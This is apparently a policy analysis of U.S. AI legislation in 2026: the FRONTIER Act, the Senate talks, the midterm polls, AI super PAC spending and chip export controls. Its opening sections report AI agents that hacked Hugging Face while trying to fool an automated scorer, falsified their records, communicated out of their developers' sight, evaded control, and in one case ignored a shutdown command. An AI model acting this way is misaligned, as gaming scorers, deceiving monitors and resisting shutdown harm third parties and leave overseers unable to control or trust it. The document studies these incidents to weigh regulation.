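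The known harm was small, though. The attack did not affect OpenAI's customers, and in late July OpenAI reported only limited effects on other services. The main model involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI had deliberately run without some of the safeguards in its public products. A skeptic of AI legislation could reasonably conclude that one company had been careless with one experiment, but OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and expected many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

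Disclosures by other companies made it harder to blame one careless developer for the breaches. On July 30 Anthropic revealed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, and it disclosed a fourth incident in September. Meta and Google also disclosed breaches. By late September OpenAI had also revealed that its agents had probed U.S. government websites over the summer, and it paused training its latest models, according to the Associated Press.

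### Would the FRONTIER Act have covered it?

Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack. If the bill had been law, OpenAI would have been in the bill's highest tier of developers. OpenAI has said only that the main model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its public models, but a model of that size very probably passed the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. The bill also covers models that a company uses only internally.

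The text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires developers to report a "critical safety incident," which can be any of four things:

- someone gets unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of the model;
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

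The incident was almost certainly reportable, at least as a loss of control, which is the category that fits best. The bill does not define the term, and OpenAI could have argued that it kept control because it could stop the tests once it noticed the problem. But that argument is weak, because OpenAI did not know for a week that its agents were attacking someone. The clause on deception might also apply, since some agents falsified their records during a test of hacking, not of deception. A court would have to decide whether fooling an automated scorer counts as subverting the developer's monitoring.

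It is much less clear when OpenAI would have had to report it. The bill gives a developer 72 hours from the time it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. OpenAI learned the facts in stages:

| What OpenAI knew | When | Report due | Timing relative to July 11, when agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | Late May | Around the end of May | About six weeks before |
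| Agents had caused an outage, and the security team had opened an incident | July 5 | July 8 | Three days before |
| Its agents had attacked Hugging Face | July 20 | July 23 | Twelve days after |

On the last reading, the law would have required a report two days after OpenAI told the public, while on the first, the government would have heard about the problem before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. The bill refers to what the "developer" learns without saying whose knowledge counts. A company whose teams don't talk to each other could therefore get a later deadline than a well-run one, which would reward poor internal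 communication.

An early report would not have stopped the attack by itself. The new Under Secretary would have had to review it, and could then have ordered a special assessment by a verification organization. An outside expert who examined OpenAI's systems in June might well have found the agents' messages, but this would have required a competent office and an available expert.

An emergency order requires an "imminent catastrophic risk," meaning one that is present or impending. The agents' conduct matches two kinds the bill lists: they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and they evaded their developer's control. But to count as catastrophic, the harm they risked must also reach the bill's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

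The attack arguably met this test while it was going on. The test is based on potential rather than actual harm, and at the worst point the agents had high-level access to several parts of a platform that many other companies use. But they were trying to fool a scorer, and there is no sign that they came close to causing a billion dollars in damage.

In practice, the Secretary of Commerce could not have acted in time, because neither he nor OpenAI knew who was behind the attack until it was over. By July 21 OpenAI was shutting down the tests, and it soon deactivated and encrypted the main model. The bill requires the Secretary to lift an order once the danger has passed, so an order against that model would have achieved little.

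An order to stop further tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part, would have been more useful, but the Secretary would still have had to find a risk on that scale before issuing it. Under the bill, the government would therefore have received information about this incident but probably would have had no power to stop a similar one. Congress could fix this by letting the Secretary pause a company's tests after any serious loss of control, whatever the likely damage.

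### Warnings from employees and company leaders

The incident did not immediately speed up work in the Senate. Ted Cruz canceled a Commerce Committee markup due before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Pressure grew in the second week of September, when several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that they feared their companies' products could threaten human survival. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, said he had resigned from Anthropic partly because AI developers sincerely believed their technology might wipe out humanity before 2030. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that alarm grew after he spoke out.

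OpenAI also called for mandatory national rules on September 9. Three days later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay proposing that the industry slow down. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed, and AI-related stocks fell around the world the following Monday. Amodei has also warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

Anthropic was also lobbying for its own bill. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, the proposal has nearly the same threshold for catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act and also relies on outside evaluators. The bills differ mainly in who can stop a release. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce decides, and courts mostly review the decision afterward. Under Anthropic's proposal, the Commerce Department would have to take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide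 whether to halt the release.

The proposal would also bar every other federal agency from ordering a company to stop releasing a model. A company that withdrew Fable 5 in June because of an export control has an obvious interest in both provisions. They still have some merit, since officials can misuse an emergency power, but the hearing could take too long in an urgent case. A company can sincerely want regulation and still try to shape it to its own advantage.

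Members of both parties responded within days. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked in their letter for a vote on their 2025 bill for compulsory testing by the Energy Department, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." Solender reports that Ted Lieu promoted a bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems, and privately suggested that Democrats create a bipartisan committee on AI if they won the House. Solender also reports that Russell Fry, a Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, were founding a caucus for small AI businesses that would also work on federal rules.

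This burst of activity came seven weeks after OpenAI's admission. The August recess explains part of the delay, but the timing suggests that warnings from people inside the companies moved lawmakers at least as much as the attack did. The two influences are hard to separate, because Hawley and Blumenthal's letter cited the hacking, and the employees' warnings would have been much easier to dismiss without it.

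### The Cruz–Klobuchar talks

The most important negotiations were among Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Senate majority leader. Cruz controlled the committee where AI bills had stalled, and Thune controlled what reached the Senate floor. A year earlier, Cruz had been trying to freeze state AI laws and let companies seek exemptions from federal rules. His willingness to negotiate is some of the best evidence for the first premise, that a demonstration can convince people who resisted regulation. However, he was still looking for a way to limit state laws.

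On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go, though Gold still considered it the most likely route to a law that year. The senators had not published a text, but aides and lobbyists described three main parts.

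The first was a duty of care, which would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The Secretary of Commerce could ask a company to prove that it was taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test its models. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable." Such a duty can cover new dangers without Congress amending the law, but it leaves companies unsure what they have to do. The duty of care in the Kids Online Safety Act had caused trouble for the same reason, although catastrophic risk is a narrower subject than harm to children.

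The second part would let the government block the release of unsafe models. A company could challenge the government's decision in federal court, but negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. Blocking releases would go well beyond Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which requires testing but lets a company release a model that does badly on the tests.

The third was preemption, under which states could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as someone using a model to design a nuclear or biological weapon.

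According to Stan, the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Government testers can use classified information and aren't paid by the companies they test. But the Commerce Department's testing center was small, and a slow government test could hold up every new model. Private auditors could probably expand faster, but they would have the conflicts of interest that already worry critics of the Illinois law.

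In a social media post, Cruz described the aim as addressing "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats." A bill limited to those threats would have left out cyberattacks and loss of control, the two dangers that the summer's incidents had shown. The final text might have been broader than his post, but his description suggests that Congress could respond to hacking by AI agents with a law about weapons, the kind of mismatch that the fifth premise warns against.

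Thune said on September 14 that Congress could set limits on the most serious threats without harming the country's position in the AI race. Two weeks later the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, which he said frustrated him. It was then unclear whether the senators would introduce a bill before the election.

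### Two bills that a single senator blocked

Other senators tried to bypass the committee by asking for unanimous consent. John Kennedy, the Louisiana Republican who had asked witnesses for specific rules in 2023, did so on September 16 for his AI Emergency Button Act. The bill would require any advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch that the company controls. He could cite a recent case in which an OpenAI agent reportedly failed to respond to a shutdown command until someone intervened manually.

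Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay. Paul's concern about vague mandates was reasonable, but a clear threshold for which models the bill covers would resolve most of it. A harder problem is that a switch helps only if someone knows when to use it. OpenAI could have stopped its tests on July 11, but did not know that it needed to.

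Cruz blocked a Democratic bill that would have required developers to provide 45 days of access to a model before releasing it. Mark Warner of Virginia had introduced the bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, with Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. President Trump's June order had asked for up to 30 days of access and let companies decline.

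Warner had sponsored a different bill in July. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) summarizes it as requiring developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 a day for noncompliance. The longer period in the later bill would have given testers more time to find dangerous abilities, but would also have added six weeks to every release. Neither bill would necessarily have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

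When he objected, Cruz was negotiating a bill that might have let the government block a model altogether, so he did not oppose all government oversight. Passing Warner's bill by unanimous consent would have given Democrats their testing rule without the concessions Cruz wanted in return. The Kennedy and Warner bills came from different parties, and in each case a Republican blocked the bill without a Senate vote.

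### The case against a new law

Trump argued against new rules on September 14, saying that existing authorities were adequate to regulate and prosecute technology companies. In a social media post the same day, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and asked when business leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He also wrote that China's president had promised to do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI," and that data centers would bring enormous economic growth.

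The government already has some power. In June it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 within days, and breaking into a computer system is a federal crime. But the main federal hacking law punishes people who break in knowingly or intentionally, and OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing. Prosecutors would struggle to apply that law to an attack that no person ordered.

Speaker Mike Johnson's concern about smothering innovation is more serious, especially when it comes to China. If American companies had to wait 45 days before each release and Chinese companies did not, the Americans would lose some of their lead each time. Smaller developers would also find it harder to pay for tests and lawyers. But accidents also cause delays. OpenAI postponed some of its largest training runs after the Hugging Face attack and paused training again in September. A rule that prevented such accidents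 could save American developers more time than it took, though nobody has shown that any of these bills would.

Companies had also made changes without a law. OpenAI published a long report on the attack, gave outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' work, and strengthened its monitoring. This is more openness than many companies show after an accident. But OpenAI chose the investigators and limited their study to one week in July. Forlini also notes that the company's report left out the instructions it had given the agents.

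The administration's alternative to a statute was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on September 29. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding." On October 4, he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force."

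An accord would let the companies start at once, without waiting for 60 senators to agree, and revise their commitments as they learn. An outside auditor might also notice the kind of poor communication between teams that let OpenAI miss its own warning signs. But the accord provides no legal way to make a company act on an auditor's findings. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all promised at the White House in 2023 to test their models before release, and all four have since reported breaches by their models.

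### Why the talks stalled

The simplest explanation is a lack of time. In mid-September, the House planned to meet for only one more week before the November 3 election, and the Senate for about three. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that by September 16 Congress had almost no chance left to act before the midterms. Kennedy told them that a broader AI bill would be impossible before the election and probably in the lame-duck session too.

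The lack of time explains why Congress did not pass a law before November, but not why three senators could not agree on a text to introduce or why the committee did not hold a markup. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after September 11, so its leaders can move quickly on a bill they consider urgent.

Trump's opposition probably made a deal harder to reach without being the original obstacle. It gave Republicans little reason to take political risks for a bill he might veto. But senators were already disagreeing again by September 11, three days before he dismissed the need for new rules. Thune still spoke in favor of limits on the day Trump spoke against them, and Cruz said at the end of the month that he still wanted to move forward.

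The accord came too late to cause the stall, since Everett and Gold reported a standstill before dawn on the day it was signed. Senators may have known that an agreement was coming, but its larger effect came afterward, when it let opponents of a law say that the companies had already accepted outside checks.

Preemption is harder to judge. It had already divided Democrats over the Obernolte–Trahan draft, and the Senate proposal included it from early September. The more a bill limited state laws, the stronger its federal rules had to be to win Democratic votes, so the dispute over testing was partly about what Democrats would get in return. Still, the reported disagreements were about how far the safety rules should go and who should run the tests. Dropping preemption would not have settled either question, and might have lost the bill Cruz's support.

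All these obstacles were probably harder to overcome because nobody had died. The main victim was a technology company, Hugging Face, which did not ask Congress for help. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly thanked OpenAI for its cooperation and argued for broader access to AI, including for people defending against attacks. After the elixir deaths of 1937, members of Congress had faced grieving families and could not easily go home without passing a law. In 2026 leaders could leave for the campaign with the bill unfinished, and few voters had a personal loss to hold against them. But deaths would not have guaranteed a law, since bereaved parents had campaigned for years for the Kids Online Safety Act and it still had not passed.

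## November 2026: public opinion, campaign money and the midterm elections

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44. Lau and colleagues wrote that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy," citing an NBC exit poll in which over half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. A mandate on AI safety would give reluctant members a strong reason to pass a binding law even without a disaster, but the polls and results are much better evidence of a mandate against data centers than of one for AI safety.

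### Most Americans want AI to slow down

In a September 2026 poll of American adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

Earlier pollsters offered different choices and also found large majorities in favor of caution. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) covered a survey for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favors a cautious approach. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) and Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* covered two more.

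| Poll | Sample | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | 1,001 voters | Slow AI down, or speed it up | 72% to 8% |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | American public | Get AI right even if progress is slower, or advance fast despite mistakes | 77% to 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
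| AP-NORC, September 2026 | American adults | AI is developing too fast, about right, or too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% |

The questions differ too much to show a trend. But most voters already wanted AI to slow down in 2023, so Mythos and the Hugging Face attack did not create this majority in 2026. It had existed for three years without leading to a federal law.

The Fox question is the most impressive of the four because it mentioned competition with China, the main argument against caution. Results were more mixed when CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults in September 2026. Most wanted to slow AI down and very few wanted to stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Senators who want mandatory testing and President Trump could therefore both cite the survey to support their positions.

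The AP-NORC poll came closer to measuring opinion on catastrophic risk. About 8 in 10 adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But people rated each goal separately, so they could call all of them important without having to choose between them. About as many wanted the government to protect workers, and most rated economic growth highly.

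Agreement is weaker on who should write the rules. In the 2023 poll, 56 percent supported a federal agency to regulate AI, 14 percent opposed one, and the rest were undecided. When Fox asked who should oversee AI, 28 percent chose the industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. About 1 in 10 wanted no regulation. Someone who wants careful development might still oppose a federal law, especially one that overrides their own state's rules.

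### What the exit poll asked

In the NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial" (23 percent) or "major" (33 percent) factor in their vote for Congress. The research firm SSRS interviewed about 80,000 voters for the poll on behalf of NBC, the Associated Press and five other media organizations, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

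The question joined two subjects, and a large sample doesn't fix that. A voter who feared that an AI system could escape human control might have answered "crucial," and so might one who had never thought about that but didn't want a noisy building nearby. An electrician hoping for work on the building could have given the same answer, because voters weren't asked what they wanted done. The total therefore doesn't show how many of them wanted a law on catastrophic risk.

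The media organizations describe the question differently. The Associated Press and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) call the subject "AI data centers," while Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports the 23 and 33 percent as answers about data centers alone. If voters understood the question to be only about data centers, the 56 percent is almost no evidence of their views on AI safety.

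The exit poll also let voters call any number of issues important, and data centers were well behind four others. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry 2026) reports that in NBC's results, 90 percent of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89 percent the cost of living, 74 percent the war in Iran and 73 percent immigration enforcement.

Other pollsters asked voters which issue mattered most to their vote. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey just before the election, 48 percent of registered voters named the cost of living, according to *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026). On a separate question, 42 percent called limiting data centers very important or the most important issue. In a late October TrueDot survey of 1,952 registered voters, only 3 percent named data centers as their top issue, which ranked them 14th out of 15 issues.

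TrueDot also tested how much the wording of such questions matters by randomly splitting its sample in half. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some." It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, then asked how much only if they said yes. Just 33 percent of that half said data centers had influenced their vote.

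OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey and might well have preferred a low number, but because respondents were split at random, the 24-point gap comes from the wording, apart from sampling error. The gap doesn't show which wording is right, because the first encourages people to give an issue some importance and the second makes it easy to give it none. The exit poll offered voters degrees of importance, like TrueDot's first version, so its 56 percent is probably somewhat high.

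### Data centers on the ballot

Lundry tracked 47 local measures on data centers in 10 states, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the count at 40 of 41. Most of the votes were lopsided. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents had gathered signatures to challenge the rezoning of 546 acres for data centers. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80 percent of voters still chose to overturn the rezoning.

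Those results are weak evidence of national opinion, because towns are more likely to hold such a vote where a project has already angered people. The 47 measures also drew only about 260,000 votes in total, while the two main Senate candidates in Texas alone received about 9.6 million, according to ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026). But national surveys also show opposition. In the CBS exit poll, 87 percent of Democrats, 78 percent of independents and 62 percent of Republicans opposed a data center in their own community.

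Much of this opposition depends on where the data center would be. When Stockton University asked New Jersey voters about data centers nationally, 40 percent supported them and 40 percent opposed them. But 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey, and 65 percent opposed them in their own town.

Distrust of AI is a fairly small part of the opposition to data centers. In August 2026, survey researchers asked 1,000 adults about data centers and had them explain any opposition in their own words. They report in TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life, 13 percent distrust of AI or its industry, and 10 percent utility bills. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centers, 23 percent said electricity bills and 15 percent said harm from AI. Still, CBS found that people who expect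 AI to do more harm than good tend to oppose data centers.

Lundry also noticed that voters were less enthusiastic about procedures. The side that wanted restrictions averaged 79 percent of the vote on specific projects but 51 percent on five measures that set up a process and didn't mention data centers. Its only defeat was in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75 percent of 430 voters rejected independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects. Five small votes are weak evidence, but they should worry supporters of the FRONTIER Act, which consists largely of audits, reports and reviews.

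### Did data centers elect Democrats?

Data centers were a prominent issue in several races that Democrats won. Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted in Ohio by about five points after calling him "the face of data centers in Ohio." Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had also taken hard lines against data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

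In the survey, opponents of data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. The issue may have won Democrats votes. But Trump had loudly championed data centers, so people who already disliked him may have turned against them for that reason. In the exit poll, about 4 in 10 voters said they had used their vote for Congress to oppose Trump, and the issues voters most often ranked first were the economy and the state of democracy.

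Voters were split on which party would handle AI better, which suggests that they did not pick Democrats for their AI policies. On data centers, however, the advocacy group Climate Power said that a Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Climate Power wants Democrats to campaign on this issue, so its number deserves some caution. But both results could easily be right, because Democrats had a clear position on data centers and had not agreed on one for frontier models.

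### Leading the Future and Public First

Two networks of political committees spent most of the campaign money meant to influence AI policy. They worked mainly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give money to candidates.

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, favors light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to Stan, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. Its Democratic arm is called Think Big, and its Republican arm is called American Mission. It also has a nonprofit that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*).

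Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead the group. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, began in June 2026 to campaign against candidates the industry favors.

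Each side accuses the other of serving a company's interests, and both have made their money hard to trace. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules.

Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). A tracker run by the writer Molly White counts only $79 million in AI super PAC spending on House and Senate races. The difference is probably spending on state races and general advertising.

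The table lists some of the main races. It also draws on Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (2026), UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* and the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

| Candidate | Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, Democrat | New York House primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against; Public First: about $15 million for | Lost |
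| Scott Wiener, Democrat | California House seat | Public First: $3 million to a committee supporting him | Won |
| Valerie Foushee, Democrat | North Carolina House primary | Public First: over $1.6 million for | Won |
| Jared Moskowitz, Democrat | Florida House seat | Leading the Future: over $300,000 for | Won |
| Darline Graham, Republican | South Carolina Senate seat | Leading the Future and a linked committee: $4.8 million for | Lost |
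| Aaron Flint, Republican | Montana House seat | Leading the Future: about $590,000 for; Guardrails Alliance: over $1 million against | Lost |
| Jimmy Gomez, Democrat | California House seat | Guardrails Alliance: over $1 million against | Lost |

Bores, a New York legislator, had helped write his state's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future wanted to make an example of him. He lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said the spending had drawn more attention to AI as an issue. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

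After the primaries, both networks mostly avoided close contests. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to competitive general election races. Late in the campaign, Leading the Future spent most heavily in support of Senator Graham, whose state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed Graham "Data Center Darline," defeated her.

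Of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates, 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but the comparison is misleading because a group can raise its success rate by backing candidates who would win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) illustrates this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which Leading the Future was modeled. Fairshake claimed to have picked the winner in about 92 percent of its races, but it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

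Both networks, though on opposite sides of the AI debate, also backed Republicans who lost close races, so the national swing to the Democrats probably mattered more than AI money. Winning candidates may not vote as their donors hope. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails on AI. The network also spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favor of state AI regulation.

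The money may have had more effect on politicians who were never targets. A member who saw what happened to Bores might decide not to sponsor a safety bill, and a count of wins and losses would not include that decision. Leading the Future can also get much of what it wants without a friendly majority. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate."

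### What moved the politicians

These polls surveyed only voters, but politicians' conduct during the campaign gives some indirect evidence of their own views, mostly about data centers. Texas Governor Greg Abbott said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development." In 2026, as opposition grew, he announced a halt to new data center permits. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it a pause in name only, and Abbott lost the election. Many other Republican candidates also backed away from unrestricted construction as the election approached.

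Pressure from constituents can evidently change a politician's position within a year, though it may not change his beliefs. It worked here because voters were angry about particular buildings, and a governor could respond by stopping permits. Voters have no comparable way to notice an untested frontier model, and few would know whether the audit rule their senator voted for was any good.

Emphasizing the race with China did not protect Republicans from this pressure. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that the "beat China" message had failed in the places where the party most needed it. This is one lobbyist's judgment, made after the party did badly in the election, and it is hard to reconcile with the CBS/YouGov poll, in which most people agreed that the country had to stay ahead.

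There is less evidence on catastrophic risk. In November, House members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, and more than two dozen had joined by the end of the month. The caucus plans to help write bills and to investigate AI malfunctions. But one of its three leaders, the Republican Nathaniel Moran, was working on a kill-switch bill before the election, so his role is not a sign that voters changed his mind.

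Campaign reporting can't separate the effects of evidence, constituents and framing on politicians, who faced all three at once. Researchers could test these effects more cleanly by giving randomly chosen lawmakers different information about AI risk and comparing what the lawmakers did next.

### A mandate for what?

Some Democrats quickly claimed a broad mandate. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressives, called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake." Senator Ed Markey promised that Democrats would send technology executives a large number of subpoenas. Carson called the night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts."

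A few winners can fairly say that their voters had AI policy in mind when they chose them. Manny Rutinel, who won a House seat in Colorado, had made his work on state AI laws central to his campaign. William Lawrence of Michigan campaigned mainly against local data centers and also called for a pause on AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will have more experience with frontier AI laws than almost anyone else in Congress.

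The evidence that the election gave Congress as a whole a mandate on AI safety is weak. Most people want the government to keep AI under control, but they wanted that before the election too, and few of them seem to have voted on it. Voters trusted the winning party no more than the other on AI, and the election was mostly about prices, corruption and Trump. Lundry's description of it as an "affordability election" fits the polls better than Casar's description of it as an earthquake. The evidence for a mandate against local data centers is much stronger, but a member of Congress could honor that mandate by making data centers pay for their own electricity, without ever voting on rules for frontier models.

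Even so, the election made it politically safer to support an AI safety law. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear angry voters on this issue more than pro-AI spending. That could help persuade the Republicans a Senate bill needs, since about half of their party's voters think AI is moving too fast. But the election gives them less reason to hurry, because a senator who lets a safety bill die in committee probably won't suffer politically either.

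## November and December 2026: chip controls advance and AI safety bills compete

The one AI question Congress moved quickly on after the election was whether China should be able to buy advanced AI chips. Chip controls are binding, and they limit who can buy the hardware for training and running advanced models. Unlike the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, they put no duties on the American companies that build those models.

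### The defense bills of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried to add the GAIN AI Act to the annual defense bill. It would have let American companies buy AI chips before a chipmaker could sell them to China. Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, lobbied against it with the White House's support, and negotiators dropped it from the bill. Banks later said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. President Trump signed the defense bill on December 18, 2025, according to Mondaq's *FY26 NDAA*. That month, his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

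On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to put three chip bills into the defense bill. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, according to Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter.

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar Nvidia and other chipmakers from selling China chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. It also aims to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in data centers abroad.
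- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require some way of locating or keeping count of advanced AI chips sent abroad, so that buyers could not quietly pass them on to China.
- The MATCH Act covers the machines that make chips, such as those of the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. American officials would first negotiate with allied governments, and the administration would then have to apply controls to foreign companies too. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines already in China. An earlier version would have banned such servicing outright.

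Lau and colleagues describe a November version of the AI OVERWATCH Act that would have made the ban permanent, so the negotiators may have shortened it. The Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200, and Trump has said repeatedly that China should not have it, so the central ban would mostly turn his existing policy into law. That would still matter, because a president could no longer reverse the ban overnight and would need Congress to change it.

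When Scott gave his approval, the negotiators had not released the final defense bill, though people involved expected it within days. Neither chamber had voted on it. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, but the House passed its version of this one in July by only 219 to 206, with six Democrats in favor, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Senate Democrats had blocked debate on theirs a week earlier over Trump's military actions in Iran and the total spending, so the chip bills could still fail because of a dispute unrelated to chips.

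### What the Nvidia scandal changed

Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it had helped get restricted chips into China.

The story drew attention to how the Commerce Department had been policing chip sales. On November 19 the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records showing that by May the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. Two of the buyers, Tencent and Alibaba, are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia said it had since stopped shipping H200s to China.

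The three bills predate the scandal. Their numbers, which the House assigns in order of introduction, show that all three were pending by the end of April 2026, six months before the story broke. The Chip Security Act dates from May 2025. The bills' sponsors therefore had plenty of time to negotiate the details, and the texts changed little at the end.

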